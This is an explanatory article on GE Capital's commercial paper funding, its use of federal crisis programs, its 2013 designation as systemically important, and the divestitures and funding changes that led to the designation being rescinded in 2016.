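# GE Capital's divestitures and the 2016 rescission of its systemically important designation

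## GE Capital and its designation as systemically important in 2013

GE Capital was the finance business of General Electric (GE), the American maker of jet engines, power turbines and medical scanners. In July 2013 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, decided that distress at GE Capital could threaten US financial stability and designated the company systemically important. The designation exposed it to stricter rules from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. GE then sold most of the business and changed how it funded the rest. In June 2016 the Council withdrew the designation, the first time it had done so for any company.

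The episode appears to be a success for regulation that puts a burden on companies whose failure would hurt others and lifts it from a company that makes itself less dangerous. Whether it was a success depends on why GE sold and where the loans and debts ended up. The answer is also of some use outside finance, because governments could write similar rules for AI developers. The danger from GE Capital came mostly from the way it borrowed.

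### How GE Capital lent and borrowed

In 2010 GE Capital's deputy treasurer, Mark Barber, described the business to staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which was examining the causes of the 2008 crisis (Scott and Duncker, 2010, *Memorandum for the Record*). He said that financing for GE products made up less than a tenth of GE Capital's activity. About a third of the business served consumers, and GE Capital was the country's largest issuer of private-label credit cards, which carry a retailer's name. The other two thirds was commercial finance, mostly secured lending, with a focus on mid-sized companies. S&P Global Ratings' *Summary* of the company lists total assets of $622 billion at the end of September 2008, of which $413 billion was commercial and $209 billion consumer.

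A bank of that size would have funded many of its loans with deposits. Depositors can withdraw their money at any time, but most leave it in the bank, partly because the government insures it up to a limit. GE Capital owned two US banks, but deposits funded only a small part of its lending. It raised most of its money from institutions and markets. At the end of 2012, when the company had already become more cautious, it had $269 billion in long-term debt and $98 billion in short-term funding, including deposits (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2016). GE reported a further $30 billion in securitization, or borrowing against pools of loans.

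The most fragile part of this was commercial paper, unsecured notes that a company sells to investors and must repay within nine months at most, often within days. GE Capital had issued such notes since 1952. In *Written Submission of GE Capital to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, Barber (2010) explained that the treasury team worked out each day how much cash it wanted, largely from the amount of old paper falling due. It then set interest rates for different maturities and offered the notes directly to investors, without the dealers that most other issuers used. The buyers were investment managers, public bodies, other companies and money market funds, which are mutual funds that hold short-term debt and let their own investors withdraw cash on demand. By 2010 fund managers made up 72% of the investors in GE Capital's paper, up from 39% in 1980. Commercial paper appealed to GE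 Capital because lenders usually accept their lowest rates on their shortest loans.

GE Capital's aircraft leases and loans to manufacturers ran for years, and it could not call that money back whenever its own notes fell due, so it repaid old notes with cash from new ones. ProPublica's *General Electric Tapped Fed to Borrow $16 Billion* puts its outstanding paper at almost $100 billion at one point in 2008, and GE's goal was an average maturity of 55 days. A company that owed $100 billion in 55-day notes, falling due evenly, would have to sell about $1.8 billion of new notes every day. If nervous buyers would lend only for a week at a time, it would have to sell about $14 billion a day to carry the same debt once the older notes had matured.

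Funding long-term loans with commercial paper invites a run. Investors in the paper earn little for taking risk and can get out within weeks by declining to renew. If they suspect that others are about to stop renewing, it makes sense to leave first even when the borrower's loans are sound, because the borrower will soon need cash that it has tied up for years. Enough suspicion can therefore cause the default that investors feared. Bank depositors have the same incentive to leave early, which governments weaken with deposit insurance, but holders of GE Capital's paper had no such insurance.

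GE Capital's treasury tried to match the length of its borrowing to the length of its loans, and it kept backup credit lines with banks in case the market closed. The credit lines were probably weaker protection in a panic than they looked, because drawing on them could frighten creditors. Scott and Duncker recorded a general understanding that borrowers do not want to draw on such lines because doing so sends a bad signal, with the lenders CIT and Countrywide as the cautionary examples.

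GE Capital's reliance on commercial paper had already caused concern in the early 2000s. After it bought the lender Heller Financial and was late in raising long-term money, commercial paper reached 49% of its total debt, according to the trade magazine Treasury & Risk (2003). Investors and rating agencies were starting to look harder at how companies funded themselves, and GE Capital decided to reduce the share to between 25% and 35%, which meant cutting about $33 billion from a peak of $117 billion. It was still the largest US issuer going into the financial crisis. At the end of 2007 it accounted for about 4% of all US commercial paper, according to The Irish Times' *GE Capital calls time on commercial paper borrowing*.

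### The funding strain of 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. The next day the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that had to write down $785 million of Lehman's commercial paper, announced that its shares were no longer worth a full dollar. Investors began pulling cash out of similar funds, which became reluctant to buy new commercial paper as they lost cash. The Washington Times (2008) reported that investors took nearly $300 billion out of funds holding corporate debt in one week. It also reported that GE, one of five companies in the world with a AAA credit rating, would drastically scale back its short-term borrowing.

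Accounts still differ on how much trouble GE Capital itself had in those weeks. Barber maintained in his submission that demand for its paper stayed strong throughout September. But according to ProPublica's *SEC After Records of Paulson’s Talks With GE’s Immelt* (2010), Hank Paulson, then Treasury secretary, wrote in a memoir that GE's chief executive, Jeff Immelt, had told him on September 8 and again on September 15 that GE was having difficulty selling its paper. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later reviewed what GE had told the public about its liquidity. Two Wall Street Journal reporters, Thomas Gryta and Ted Mann, wrote in their book *Lights Out* that GE knew of the problem and did not tell investors. Sheffer (2020), who was at GE during those events, rejected the charge in *What ‘Lights Out’ gets wrong about GE*.

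The two accounts may differ less than they appear to. Barber also described a shift in demand toward shorter maturities, which increased the amount of paper that issuers had to sell each day. An issuer in that position can sell everything it offers and still become more exposed to a loss of funding every week. In any case, GE acted as if it saw a serious threat. It put $15 billion into GE Capital and strengthened a standing agreement to support GE Capital's income, and GE Capital turned to two federal programs.

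The Federal Reserve ran one of them, the Commercial Paper Funding Facility. It announced the facility on October 7 and began buying on October 27. The New York Fed lent money to a specially created company, which bought three-month paper directly from highly rated issuers that might otherwise have found no buyers. Under the terms in the Federal Reserve's *Commercial Paper Funding Facility (CPFF)*, each issuer paid a registration fee of 0.1% of the maximum it could sell to the facility. Barber put GE's fee at about $100 million, which implies a ceiling of about $100 billion, roughly all the paper GE had outstanding at the peak. GE sold much less, $16 billion over several weeks in late 2008, according to Federal Reserve data reported by ProPublica. The existence of the backstop may have mattered more than the cash. CNNMoney's *GE under siege* (2008) treated the Fed's announcement as a signal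 of support for the commercial paper market's biggest player. Issuers repaid all the paper that the facility bought.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, provided the larger help. On October 14 it announced the Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program, which guaranteed newly issued unsecured debt of banks and certain related companies. GE Capital did not qualify at first. It was a savings and loan holding company because it owned a savings bank, GE Money Bank in Salt Lake City. The program admitted such companies only if they engaged solely in activities permitted to financial holding companies, and GE Capital did not. According to *The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the crisis, GE Capital instead applied as an affiliate of an insured bank, with the endorsement of that bank's regulator. GE agreed to cover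 any loss that the FDIC might suffer. ProPublica's *How a Loophole Benefits General Electric* reports that regulators loosened the rules partly because of behind-the-scenes appeals from GE, and that the company gained access through two small Utah institutions.

The FDIC approved the application on November 12, and GE Capital started issuing guaranteed debt the next day. Because the guarantee let it borrow at lower rates, it soon stopped selling commercial paper to the Federal Reserve. By the time the program closed, it had issued $130.85 billion of guaranteed debt in 4,328 issues. Only Citigroup issued more, at $175.9 billion, while Bank of America issued a few million dollars less than GE Capital. GE Capital's total counts every note it issued, including short-term notes that it repaid and replaced, so it overstates the amount the FDIC was guaranteeing on any given day. Guaranteed debt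 outstanding across all participants peaked at almost $350 billion.

GE paid $2.3 billion in fees for the guarantee, according to Scott and Duncker, and the FDIC never had to pay a claim on GE Capital's debt. The FDIC's history cites a comparison, based on a sample of banks, that put the market cost of similar protection in November 2008 at about 2.55% a year. The agency first proposed a flat fee of 0.75% and finally adopted fees of 0.5% to 1%, depending on maturity. These figures are for banks in general and do not apply directly to GE Capital, but they suggest that participants paid less than the market price. GE Capital had drawn heavily on support that regulators had designed for banks, although they did not class the company as a bank.

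### The Council's powers and legal test

Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Council to identify risks to US financial stability, promote market discipline and respond to emerging threats. Its ten voting members include the Treasury secretary, the heads of the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the SEC, other federal regulators, and an independent member with insurance expertise. The act also gave the Council the power to designate nonbank financial companies as systemically important. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, the Council designated four companies between 2013 and 2015: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and GE Capital.

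A designated company comes under Federal Reserve supervision and enhanced prudential standards, which include stricter requirements on capital, liquidity, stress tests and governance. The Council can designate a company if it finds that the company's "material financial distress" could threaten US financial stability, or that the nature, size, interconnectedness or mix of its activities could do so. It used the distress ground for GE Capital. On either ground, Congress requires the Council to weigh ten factors, including how much the company has borrowed relative to its own capital, its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a source of credit, how far other regulators already oversee it, and its reliance on short-term funding.

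Under the Council's guidance, a company is in material financial distress when it is in imminent danger of insolvency or of defaulting on its obligations. A threat to financial stability exists if markets, or the flow of money from savers to borrowers, would be impaired severely enough to significantly damage the broader economy. The Council assumes that the company is close to failing and asks how far the harm would spread. It does not have to show that failure is likely, so a strong credit rating did not rule out designation. GE was still rated AA+ a year before the designation, and its ownership of GE Capital supported the subsidiary's rating.

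The damage that a company's failure would do to others matters when the Council considers rescinding a designation as well as when it makes one. To have its designation rescinded, a company must show that its failure would do less damage, not just that it has become less likely to fail.

The Council's guidance describes three transmission channels, the routes by which distress at one company could reach others:

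- **Exposure.** Creditors, trading partners and investors lose money or access to it because of their dealings with the company, badly enough that they get into difficulty themselves.
- **Asset liquidation.** The company sells assets in a hurry, prices fall, and other firms with similar holdings take losses or lose funding.
- **Critical function or service.** The company stops providing something on which others rely and for which they have no ready substitute.

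Complexity can make these problems worse. If a bankruptcy court would struggle to break up the company, the Council can treat that as a reason to designate it.

The Council must review each designation at least once a year. It rescinds a designation if at least two thirds of its voting members then serving, including the chair, decide that the company no longer meets the legal standard.

### What the Council found

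The Financial Stability Oversight Council based its figures on 2012. At the end of that year, GE Capital was smaller than in 2008 but still among the largest financial companies in the United States. Its long-term debt equaled 49% of its assets, which implies total assets of roughly $550 billion. When the Council later summarized its 2013 findings, it traced the threat mainly to exposure and asset liquidation, and added that the loss of GE Capital's services could worsen the damage.

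The exposure finding began with GE Capital's commercial paper. The company had $43 billion outstanding and was the largest participant in the US market, with a 3.3% share. The Council judged that investors in this market were generally averse to risk and could withdraw quickly if GE Capital failed to meet its obligations. Large, interconnected institutions, including money market funds, held most of the paper. The Council particularly feared that distress at GE Capital would cause several of these funds to "break the buck".

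The phrase comes from the way money market funds priced their shares. A fund kept each share at $1.00 so that investors could treat it much like cash in a bank. It could do this only while its holdings were worth very nearly $1.00 per share. If an issuer defaulted and the losses were large enough, the fund had to reprice its shares below a dollar. Investors who had withdrawn the day before got the full dollar, and those who stayed shared the loss. The first sign of trouble therefore gave every investor a reason to leave at once, including investors in other funds that might hold the same paper.

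The Council reasoned that a run on money market funds would drain cash from the commercial paper market and other short-term funding markets. Large global banks also borrow in those markets. If they lost funding too, they would lend less, and the distress would spread to firms that had never dealt with GE Capital. The Council added that GE Capital's long-term debt, securitized debt, derivatives and credit lines all increased other large institutions' exposure to the company.

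Although GE Capital's market share was only 3.3%, the finding depends mainly on who held its commercial paper and what those holders would do under stress. The Council could look to 2008, when a write-down of $785 million at a single fund preceded withdrawals across the industry. GE Capital's outstanding paper in 2012 was more than fifty times that amount. The comparison is limited because Lehman's collapse frightened investors for many reasons at once. Part of the weakness also lay in the design of the funds rather than in GE Capital. The SEC was already working on that problem when the Council took up the case, and adopted reforms in July 2014.

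GE Capital had also become much less dependent on commercial paper by then. Its outstanding paper had fallen from $117 billion in 2001, when it made up 6% of the market, to $47 billion in 2009 and then to $43 billion. This reduction before the designation was larger than the amount that remained, and any assessment of the designation's effects has to account for it. S&P Global Ratings' *General Electric Capital Corp* (2012) still listed a high concentration of wholesale and short-term funding as a weakness, while noting that short-term funding had dropped significantly.

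The asset liquidation finding followed from the same borrowing. A company that cannot renew its notes has to raise cash another way, most obviously by stopping lending or selling assets. GE Capital held a large portfolio comparable to those of the biggest financial institutions. The Council concluded that selling it rapidly could lower the value of similar assets elsewhere and set off a wider round of fire sales, in which firms need cash too urgently to wait for a fair price.

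Asset sales by GE Capital could cause losses at other firms. Suppose a bank holds $100 billion of similar loans and has $8 billion of capital to absorb losses. If GE Capital's sales push the price of such loans down by 2% and the bank has to recognize the drop, it loses $2 billion, a quarter of its capital. One quick way to repair its balance sheet is to sell some of its own loans, which pushes prices down further. But banks value many of the loans they intend to keep at cost rather than at market prices, so a fall in market prices does not directly affect their accounts. The Council's published summary did not estimate how far prices would fall, so outsiders cannot tell how severe a spiral it expected. The argument about credit is easier to accept. GE Capital relied on wholesale markets, and losing access to them could force it to cut lending to companies and consumers, whatever happened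 to asset prices.

GE Capital was one of the largest US providers of loans and leases to mid-sized companies, revolving consumer credit such as credit cards, and aviation finance. At the end of 2012, its borrowers included 57 million American consumers, 201,000 small businesses reached through retail programs, and more than 243,000 commercial customers. GE put its loans to consumers at $72 billion.

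These numbers measure GE Capital's reach, but not whether its customers could have borrowed elsewhere. In an ordinary year, rivals would have competed for a retailer's credit card program if GE Capital had dropped it. The Council worried that if GE Capital pulled back during wider financial stress and a weak economy, other lenders would be pulling back too, and borrowers might not find a replacement for some time. This concern is reasonable but harder to establish than the risk of a run on short-term debt, and the Council gave it less weight.

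The Council also found that GE Capital's complexity, the connections among its companies and the potential difficulty of winding it up made the risk worse. Creditors who don't know which subsidiary owes them money, or when a court will release the money, have more reason to withdraw their funding early.

The Federal Reserve had supervised GE Capital since July 2011 because the company owned a savings bank, as GE Capital noted in a later regulatory filing. The Council considered this supervision but said that designation would give it and the Federal Reserve additional authority. The 2013 designation therefore increased federal oversight of GE Capital and applied whether or not the company owned a savings bank.

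The minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2013) for June 3, 2013, record unanimous votes to propose designating AIG and GE Capital, with SEC chair Mary Jo White recused from the GE Capital vote. Members split 7 to 2 over another company, which the minutes do not name. GE Capital could have requested a hearing to contest its proposed designation but did not. On July 8, the Council made the designation final by nine votes to none, with White again recused, according to its *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding American International Group, Inc* (2013), which also covers GE Capital. The Federal Reserve issued its final order imposing stricter rules, *Application of Enhanced Prudential Standards and Reporting Requirements to General Electric Capital* (2015), two years later.

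## How GE sold most of GE Capital's assets

When the Federal Reserve issued that order in July 2015, GE was already three months into a plan to leave most kinds of lending. It had started selling parts of GE Capital even earlier, and had begun to separate its American credit card business in 2014. Those earlier decisions account for a large share of the total reduction.

### The plan of April 10, 2015

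GE (2015) announced on April 10 that it would sell most of GE Capital within 24 months and keep only the finance operations that supported its industrial businesses. The businesses for sale were its commercial real estate, most of its commercial lending and leasing, and all of its consumer lending, including all its U.S. and foreign banks. They accounted for about $200 billion of ending net investment (ENI), GE's measure of the capital invested in its finance business. ENI is smaller than total assets, and GE used it for most of its targets and progress reports.

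GE planned to keep businesses with about $90 billion of ENI, of which about $40 billion was in the United States. GE Capital Aviation Services leased aircraft to airlines. At the end of 2014 it owned 1,443 aircraft, all but three of them on lease. Energy Financial Services invested in energy projects, and Healthcare Equipment Finance provided loans and leases secured by medical equipment. GE Capital also kept a portfolio of old life, health and annuity policies, to which it had added almost no new business since 2006.

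According to the announcement, GE Capital had $363 billion of ENI at the end of 2014. The new plan would remove $200 billion, and exits GE had already announced, including Synchrony Financial (the credit card business), would remove another $75 billion, leaving $88 billion.

GE expected the sales to result in about $16 billion of after-tax charges in the first quarter of 2015, about $12 billion of them non-cash. Part of the total was tax on foreign earnings that GE would now bring home. Much of the rest came from lowering the recorded value of assets. A lender that intends to hold an asset for many years can often carry it at a value based on the income it will bring in over that time. Once the lender decides to sell, it has to recognize a loss if the market price is lower. GE also had to write off some goodwill, which is the amount by which the price of past acquisitions had exceeded the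 value of their identifiable assets.

GE expected the sales to let GE Capital pay it about $35 billion in dividends, if regulators approved. Most of this would be returned capital rather than profit on the sales. A finance company funds its loans partly with borrowed money and partly with its owner's capital, which absorbs losses. Once it sells the loans and repays the debt, it can return that capital to the owner. GE planned to spend the $35 billion on buying back its shares, and its board authorized buybacks of up to $50 billion. GE expected the reduction in shares to maintain its earnings per share even though it was giving up GE Capital's income. It forecast that industrial businesses would produce more than 90% of its earnings by 2018, up from 58% in 2014.

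In the announcement, GE also committed to work with regulators to end the designation. GE had discussed the plan with the Council's staff beforehand, though it presented the sales mainly as a response to poor returns in large finance companies that relied on wholesale funding.

Selling so many assets could also have breached the covenants on GE Capital's existing bonds, which restricted what the company could do while it still owed the money. GE therefore merged General Electric Capital Corporation into GE and placed the remaining finance businesses under a new holding company, GE Capital Global Holdings. In its resolution plan, which described how regulators could wind the company down in a crisis, GE Capital (2015) said the merger would ensure compliance with the covenants as the sales went ahead. GE completed the reorganization by December 3, 2015, and the systemically important designation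 passed to the new company.

### Sales that came before the plan

GE Capital's ENI, GE's own measure of its size, fell by almost a third before GE announced the plan, from $538 billion in 2008 to $363 billion at the end of 2014. Most of that period came before the designation in July 2013.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council counted GE Capital's disposals from the end of 2012 and dated the first to 2013. GE Capital's total assets were about $549 billion at the end of 2012 and $500 billion at the end of 2014. About $50 billion of the decline therefore appears to have come before 2015, although the two figures come from reports that used slightly different accounting rules.

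Several of the deals that GE Capital closed in 2015 also began before the April announcement. It agreed to sell Budapest Bank to the Hungarian government in the last quarter of 2014, and its consumer lending business in Australia and New Zealand in the first quarter of 2015. The biggest of these earlier decisions was to exit Synchrony in stages, which GE began with a public offering in the summer of 2014.

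GE Capital's resolution plan separated these deals from those that followed the April announcement. The company expected to dispose of $310 billion of assets in all, measured from the end of 2014. The April plan accounted for $216 billion, and Synchrony and the other earlier deals for $94 billion. About 30% of the disposals were therefore outside the April plan, and GE's reasons for adopting that plan don't explain them.

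### What GE disposed of and who took it

On March 31, 2016, when GE Capital asked the Council to rescind the designation, GE (2016) published a list of everything it had disposed of since the end of 2012. The list included the transfer of its remaining US deposits, which was due to close in April. The table groups the entries by type and adds the main buyers that GE Capital named in its resolution plan.

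| Type of business | Assets | What GE Capital gave up | Main buyers or recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial lending and leasing | $99 billion | Loans and leases to companies, inventory finance, vehicle fleets, railcars, corporate aircraft | Wells Fargo, Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, Element Financial, Arval, Capital One, Bank of Montreal |
| Synchrony Financial | $87 billion | US store credit cards and Synchrony Bank | GE shareholders, after a public offering of a minority stake |
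| Commercial real estate | $50 billion | Property loans and directly owned property worldwide | Blackstone funds, Wells Fargo, Shinsei Bank |
| Nonbank consumer finance | $24 billion | UK mortgages; consumer lending in South Korea, Australia and New Zealand | Värde Partners, KKR and Deutsche Bank for Australia and New Zealand; several buyers for the UK mortgages |
| Foreign banks | $14 billion | Banks in Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands, Hungary, Russia and Latvia | Hungarian government for Budapest Bank |

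Commercial lending and leasing was the largest category and the most scattered. About $17 billion of it was sponsor finance, which is lending to companies that private equity firms own or are buying. Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which invests the country's public pension savings, bought the American part of this business and a portfolio of bank loans, $12.1 billion in all. Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation of Japan bought $2.7 billion of sponsor finance in Europe. GE Capital sold $10.2 billion of vehicle fleet business to Element Financial and to Arval, a subsidiary of the French bank BNP Paribas. Capital One bought $8.7 billion of American healthcare loans, and Bank of Montreal bought $8.2 billion of transportation finance in the United States and Canada.

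GE announced the first big deal under the plan, the real estate sale, on the same day as the plan itself. Funds managed by the investment firm Blackstone agreed to buy most of the portfolio, and Wells Fargo agreed to take some of the loans on which borrowers were keeping up their payments. GE valued the transactions at about $26.5 billion, including $4 billion that it was still negotiating to sell to other buyers. By December 18, 2015, GE Capital had closed sales of $33 billion of commercial real estate.

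British mortgages, at $15 billion, were the largest item in consumer finance outside the banks. The foreign banks were the smallest category by assets, and GE probably sold many of them early. Budapest Bank, at $3.4 billion, is the only one GE Capital named among the deals it closed in 2015.

GE sold quickly, announcing deals for $68 billion of assets by mid-July 2015 (GE, 2015). Aris Kekedjian, the executive in charge of the sales, wanted to complete most of them before the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Rates were close to record lows, and GE Capital's loans offered investors a decent return that was hard to find elsewhere. By April 1, 2016, GE had signed about $165 billion of deals under the plan and closed $145 billion (GE, 2016). It asked for rescission when the transformation was almost 80% complete and kept selling afterward. In October 2016, GE reported totals of $193 billion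 signed and $175 billion closed (GE, 2016).

### The sale to Wells Fargo

The largest sale under the plan was to Wells Fargo, one of the biggest American banks. GE (2015) announced on October 13, 2015, that the bank would buy three commercial lending businesses with about $32 billion of assets and 3,000 employees. Wells Fargo said roughly 90% of the loans and leases were based in the United States and Canada.

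The first business, Commercial Distribution Finance, financed goods such as boats, recreational vehicles and appliances on their way from manufacturers to dealers, so a dealer could fill a showroom before any customer had paid. Vendor Finance provided loans and leases under equipment makers' brand names, so a company buying a photocopier or a forklift could arrange credit at the same time. The third part was a portfolio of secured loans and leases to mid-sized companies, a type of lending in which the Council had counted GE Capital among the largest US providers.

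Most of the deal closed on March 1, 2016. That part covered $27 billion of assets, according to GE (2016), including about $24 billion of loans, according to a statement from the bank published in the trade magazine Farm Equipment. Outside North America, GE Capital completed the sale in stages. It transferred the last piece, inventory finance in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, on October 3.

On the day of closing, GE Capital exchanged $27 billion of loans and other assets for cash. GE did not disclose the price, but if it was near the recorded value, total assets hardly changed that day. They fell only as GE Capital used the cash. The closing released about $4 billion of capital for dividends to GE, which implies that borrowing had funded roughly $23 billion of the assets sold. GE Capital could use the cash to repay debt as it came due, which would reduce total assets by the same amount.

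GE described the sale as subject only to "customary closing conditions" and did not name any regulator that had to approve it, but the dividends it expected from the sale needed regulatory approval.

Bank deposits were harder to transfer. GE Capital Bank, an industrial bank in Utah, made commercial loans and funded them mostly with deposits collected online or through brokers. Goldman Sachs wanted the deposits and the online platform but not the loans. The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Acquisition of Assets and Assumption of Liabilities* (2016) describes a transfer of about $17 billion of the bank's $18.2 billion in deposits, along with technology and other assets worth about 1% of the bank's total. The transfer therefore consisted almost entirely of debt to depositors. A bank that takes over deposits normally receives a similar amount of cash, because it will have to repay the depositors.

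The transaction needed approval from the Federal Reserve, the Goldman Sachs bank's state regulator in New York, and Utah's Department of Financial Institutions. Under the Bank Merger Act, the Federal Reserve had to consider competition, the banks' resources and anti-money-laundering controls, the needs of the communities they served, and the risk to financial stability. The Federal Reserve took comments for more than 70 days and heard from 84 people and organizations. About 53 of them opposed the deal, wanted conditions attached or had other concerns. Many questioned Goldman Sachs's record of lending in poorer communities, and some argued that a company already "too big to fail" should not grow.

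The Federal Reserve approved the transfer on March 21, 2016. Goldman Sachs would have about $95 billion of deposits afterward, less than 1% of the national total and below the 10% legal limit for such deals. The transfer closed on April 18, ten weeks before the Council's vote. That left GE Capital with no insured deposits in the United States.

### The Synchrony separation

GE gave up Synchrony, which ran its private-label credit cards, in two steps. In the first, completed on August 5, 2014, public investors acquired about 15% of Synchrony's shares through an initial public offering, and GE Capital kept 84.6%. Because a parent company has to report all the assets and debts of a subsidiary it controls, GE Capital's balance sheet still included the whole business more than a year later.

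The second step needed the Federal Reserve's approval. Synchrony owned a savings bank, so it had to qualify as a savings and loan holding company to become independent. The Federal Reserve (2015) approved this on October 14. It argued in its order, as quoted in MLex's *Synchrony Financial can break away from GE, Fed says* (2015), that the separation would make the US financial system more stable by making GE less complex and less connected to other firms.

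GE opened an exchange offer five days later. Its shareholders could exchange some, all or none of their GE shares for Synchrony shares. To encourage them, GE valued Synchrony at a 7% discount to its market price, and GE (2015) told investors they would receive about $107.53 of Synchrony stock for every $100 of GE stock. At the final prices, this came to 1.0505 Synchrony shares for each GE share.

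On November 17, GE accepted about 671 million of its own shares, roughly 31% of those shareholders had offered, in exchange for all 705 million of its Synchrony shares (GE, 2015). The exchange retired 6.6% of GE's stock. Buying the same number of shares on the market would have cost $20.4 billion at the previous day's closing price.

GE paid for its own shares with Synchrony stock, so the exchange brought in no cash to replace the assets that left. General Electric Capital Corporation's *Unaudited Pro Forma Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2015) shows that if the separation had already happened by September 30, 2015, total assets on that date would have fallen from $433.8 billion to $347.2 billion. The drop of nearly $87 billion included $60.2 billion of loans, $12.3 billion of cash, $8.6 billion of goodwill and a small amount of energy assets that moved to GE in the same transaction.

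Synchrony's separation also reduced GE Capital's bank deposits by $40.5 billion, its securitization debt by $13.6 billion and its other long-term borrowing by $10.2 billion. It therefore accounts for much of the improvement in GE Capital's funding, as well as much of the reduction in its size. The separation also removed GE Capital's American savings bank. GE and its finance subsidiary then gave up their status as savings and loan holding companies, which had brought GE Capital under Federal Reserve supervision in 2011. After that, the designation kept GE Capital as a whole under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

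### Why the totals differ

In its request for rescission, GE reported that total assets had fallen by $284 billion, from $549 billion at the end of 2012 to $265 billion. It listed disposals totaling $272 billion, though the individual entries add up to $274 billion, a difference small enough to come from rounding. The stated total is about $12 billion less than the fall in assets.

The total assets figure covers everything the company owns on one day, while the list adds up transactions that closed over more than three years. GE valued the assets it sold under the April 2015 plan as of the end of 2014, and all other disposals as of the day they closed. Asset amounts changed between the end of 2014 and closing as borrowers repaid loans and took out new ones. The businesses that GE agreed to sell to Wells Fargo, for example, had $33.8 billion of assets at the end of 2014 but about $31 billion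 by the time most of the sale closed. Synchrony's assets grew from $83 billion at the end of 2014 to $87 billion when it left GE.

GE Capital's cash and similar holdings rose from $57 billion to $77 billion over the period, because it had not yet spent everything it received from buyers. Its other assets fell by $303 billion, from $492 billion to $189 billion. The listed disposals can account for at most $272 billion of that, and probably less, because Synchrony took more than $12 billion of cash with it. At least $31 billion of the decline must have come from something else. The most likely causes are loans that borrowers repaid and GE Capital did not replace, and the write-downs and goodwill charges that followed the April decision. GE Capital was also still buying in the areas it meant to keep. In January 2015 it bought Milestone Aviation Group, which leases helicopters, for about $1.8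 billion.

The $284 billion and $272 billion figures are therefore close partly by coincidence. GE Capital's loans, property and other noncash assets shrank by more than it sold, but its cash grew, which offset some of the difference.

A third set of totals uses ENI. At the end of 2014, GE reported ENI of $363 billion, which was $137 billion less than GE Capital's total assets of $500 billion. The balance sheet in GE Capital's resolution plan accounts for most of the difference. It shows $74 billion of cash and about $60 billion of liabilities other than borrowing, including obligations to insurance policyholders, unpaid bills and deferred taxes. Subtracting both from total assets leaves about $366 billion.

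| | ENI | Total assets |
|---|---|---|
| All of GE Capital, end of 2014 | $363 billion | $500 billion |
| Sales under the April 2015 plan | about $200 billion | $216 billion |
| Synchrony and other earlier deals | $75 billion | $94 billion |
| Synchrony alone | $65 billion | $83 billion (end of 2014) or $87 billion (at separation) |
| Wells Fargo deal, as announced | $30 billion | $32 billion |

The two measures are close for the Wells Fargo deal because it consisted mostly of loans and leases. They differ more for Synchrony, which held a lot of cash, and for GE Capital as a whole, which also had the old insurance policies. GE's later progress reports use ENI and cover only the April plan. Adding the $175 billion of sales that GE had closed by October 2016 to Synchrony's $87 billion would therefore mix two measures and would still omit the smaller sales that GE had agreed to before April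 2015.

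## How GE Capital cut its short-term funding

The Council designated GE Capital in 2013 mainly because of how it borrowed. GE therefore had to change how it funded the business as well as shrink it. If it had halved the business but kept funding it with notes that fell due within weeks, investors could still have started a run.

At the end of 2012, GE Capital reported $397 billion of borrowings and bank deposits. About $98 billion was short-term funding, $269 billion was long-term debt and $30 billion was securitization debt. By early 2016 the total was $176 billion, with $14 billion in short-term funding, $159 billion in long-term debt and $3 billion in securitization debt. Short-term funding fell from a quarter of the total to about 8%.

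If GE Capital had cut every type of funding by the same percentage, it would still have had about $43 billion of short-term funding in 2016. By that measure, GE Capital's smaller size explains about two thirds of the $84 billion reduction in short-term funding, and a shift toward longer-term debt explains the rest.

### What fell, and when

In its request for rescission, GE called GE Capital's short-term funding "runnable liabilities". The category covered commercial paper, deposits, overnight loans from banks, and repurchase agreements, which are short loans secured by securities. It also included GE Interest Plus, a program through which GE Capital borrowed directly from individual investors. It left out long-term debt that was about to come due.

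| | End of 2012 | End of 2014 | Early 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial paper | $43 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| Deposits | $47 billion | $63 billion | $9 billion |
| Interest Plus and other | about $8 billion | at least $5.5 billion | close to zero |
| All short-term funding | $98 billion | at least $93 billion | $14 billion |

In the two years after 2012, GE Capital cut its commercial paper by $18 billion, but its deposits grew by $16 billion and its total short-term funding barely changed. Almost all of the reduction in short-term funding came in 2015 and early 2016, as GE carried out the Synchrony separation and the April 2015 plan. The 2014 figures come from GE Capital's resolution plan.

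Replacing commercial paper with deposits probably made a run less likely, because deposit insurance gives savers less reason to withdraw their money. But $26 billion of the $30 billion in deposits at GE Capital's US banks at the end of 2012 was brokered, meaning it was gathered through intermediaries instead of from the banks' own customers. The Financial Stability Oversight Council considered brokered deposits less stable than other deposits.

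GE Capital's commercial paper had been falling since well before the designation, from $101 billion in the last quarter of 2007. In April 2015, GE set a target of about $5 billion by the end of the year, and GE Capital met it.

GE also reported that GE Capital's share of the US commercial paper market had fallen from 3.3% to less than 0.1%. GE's *Form 10-Q* (2016), its first-quarter report to investors, shows that only $0.65 billion of GE Capital's $5 billion of commercial paper was American at the end of 2015, the date GE used for the market share. The rest was foreign. Three months later the total was the same, but $3 billion was American. The Council's 2012 figures imply a market of roughly $1.3 trillion, so GE Capital's share would then have been about 0.2%, still tiny but higher than the published figure.

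By GE's count, 51 money market funds held GE Capital's commercial paper in 2012, and none did at the end of 2015. GE Capital then sold more paper in the United States, and GE did not publish a later count. Even if some funds had returned, they could have held only a small fraction of what they held in 2012.

GE Capital's commercial paper averaged $5.0 billion during the first quarter of 2016 and never exceeded $5.1 billion. The company was not temporarily repaying this debt just before the quarter ended, a practice that makes some companies' published balance sheets look safer than they are on an ordinary day.

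Deposits fell mainly because GE Capital gave up the banks that held them. Synchrony's departure and the transfer to Goldman Sachs together removed $58 billion in deposits. This was slightly more than the net decline since 2014 because deposits had kept growing before they left. The remaining $9 billion was in banks outside the United States, which GE also planned to exit. GE Capital closed the Interest Plus program at the end of August 2015.

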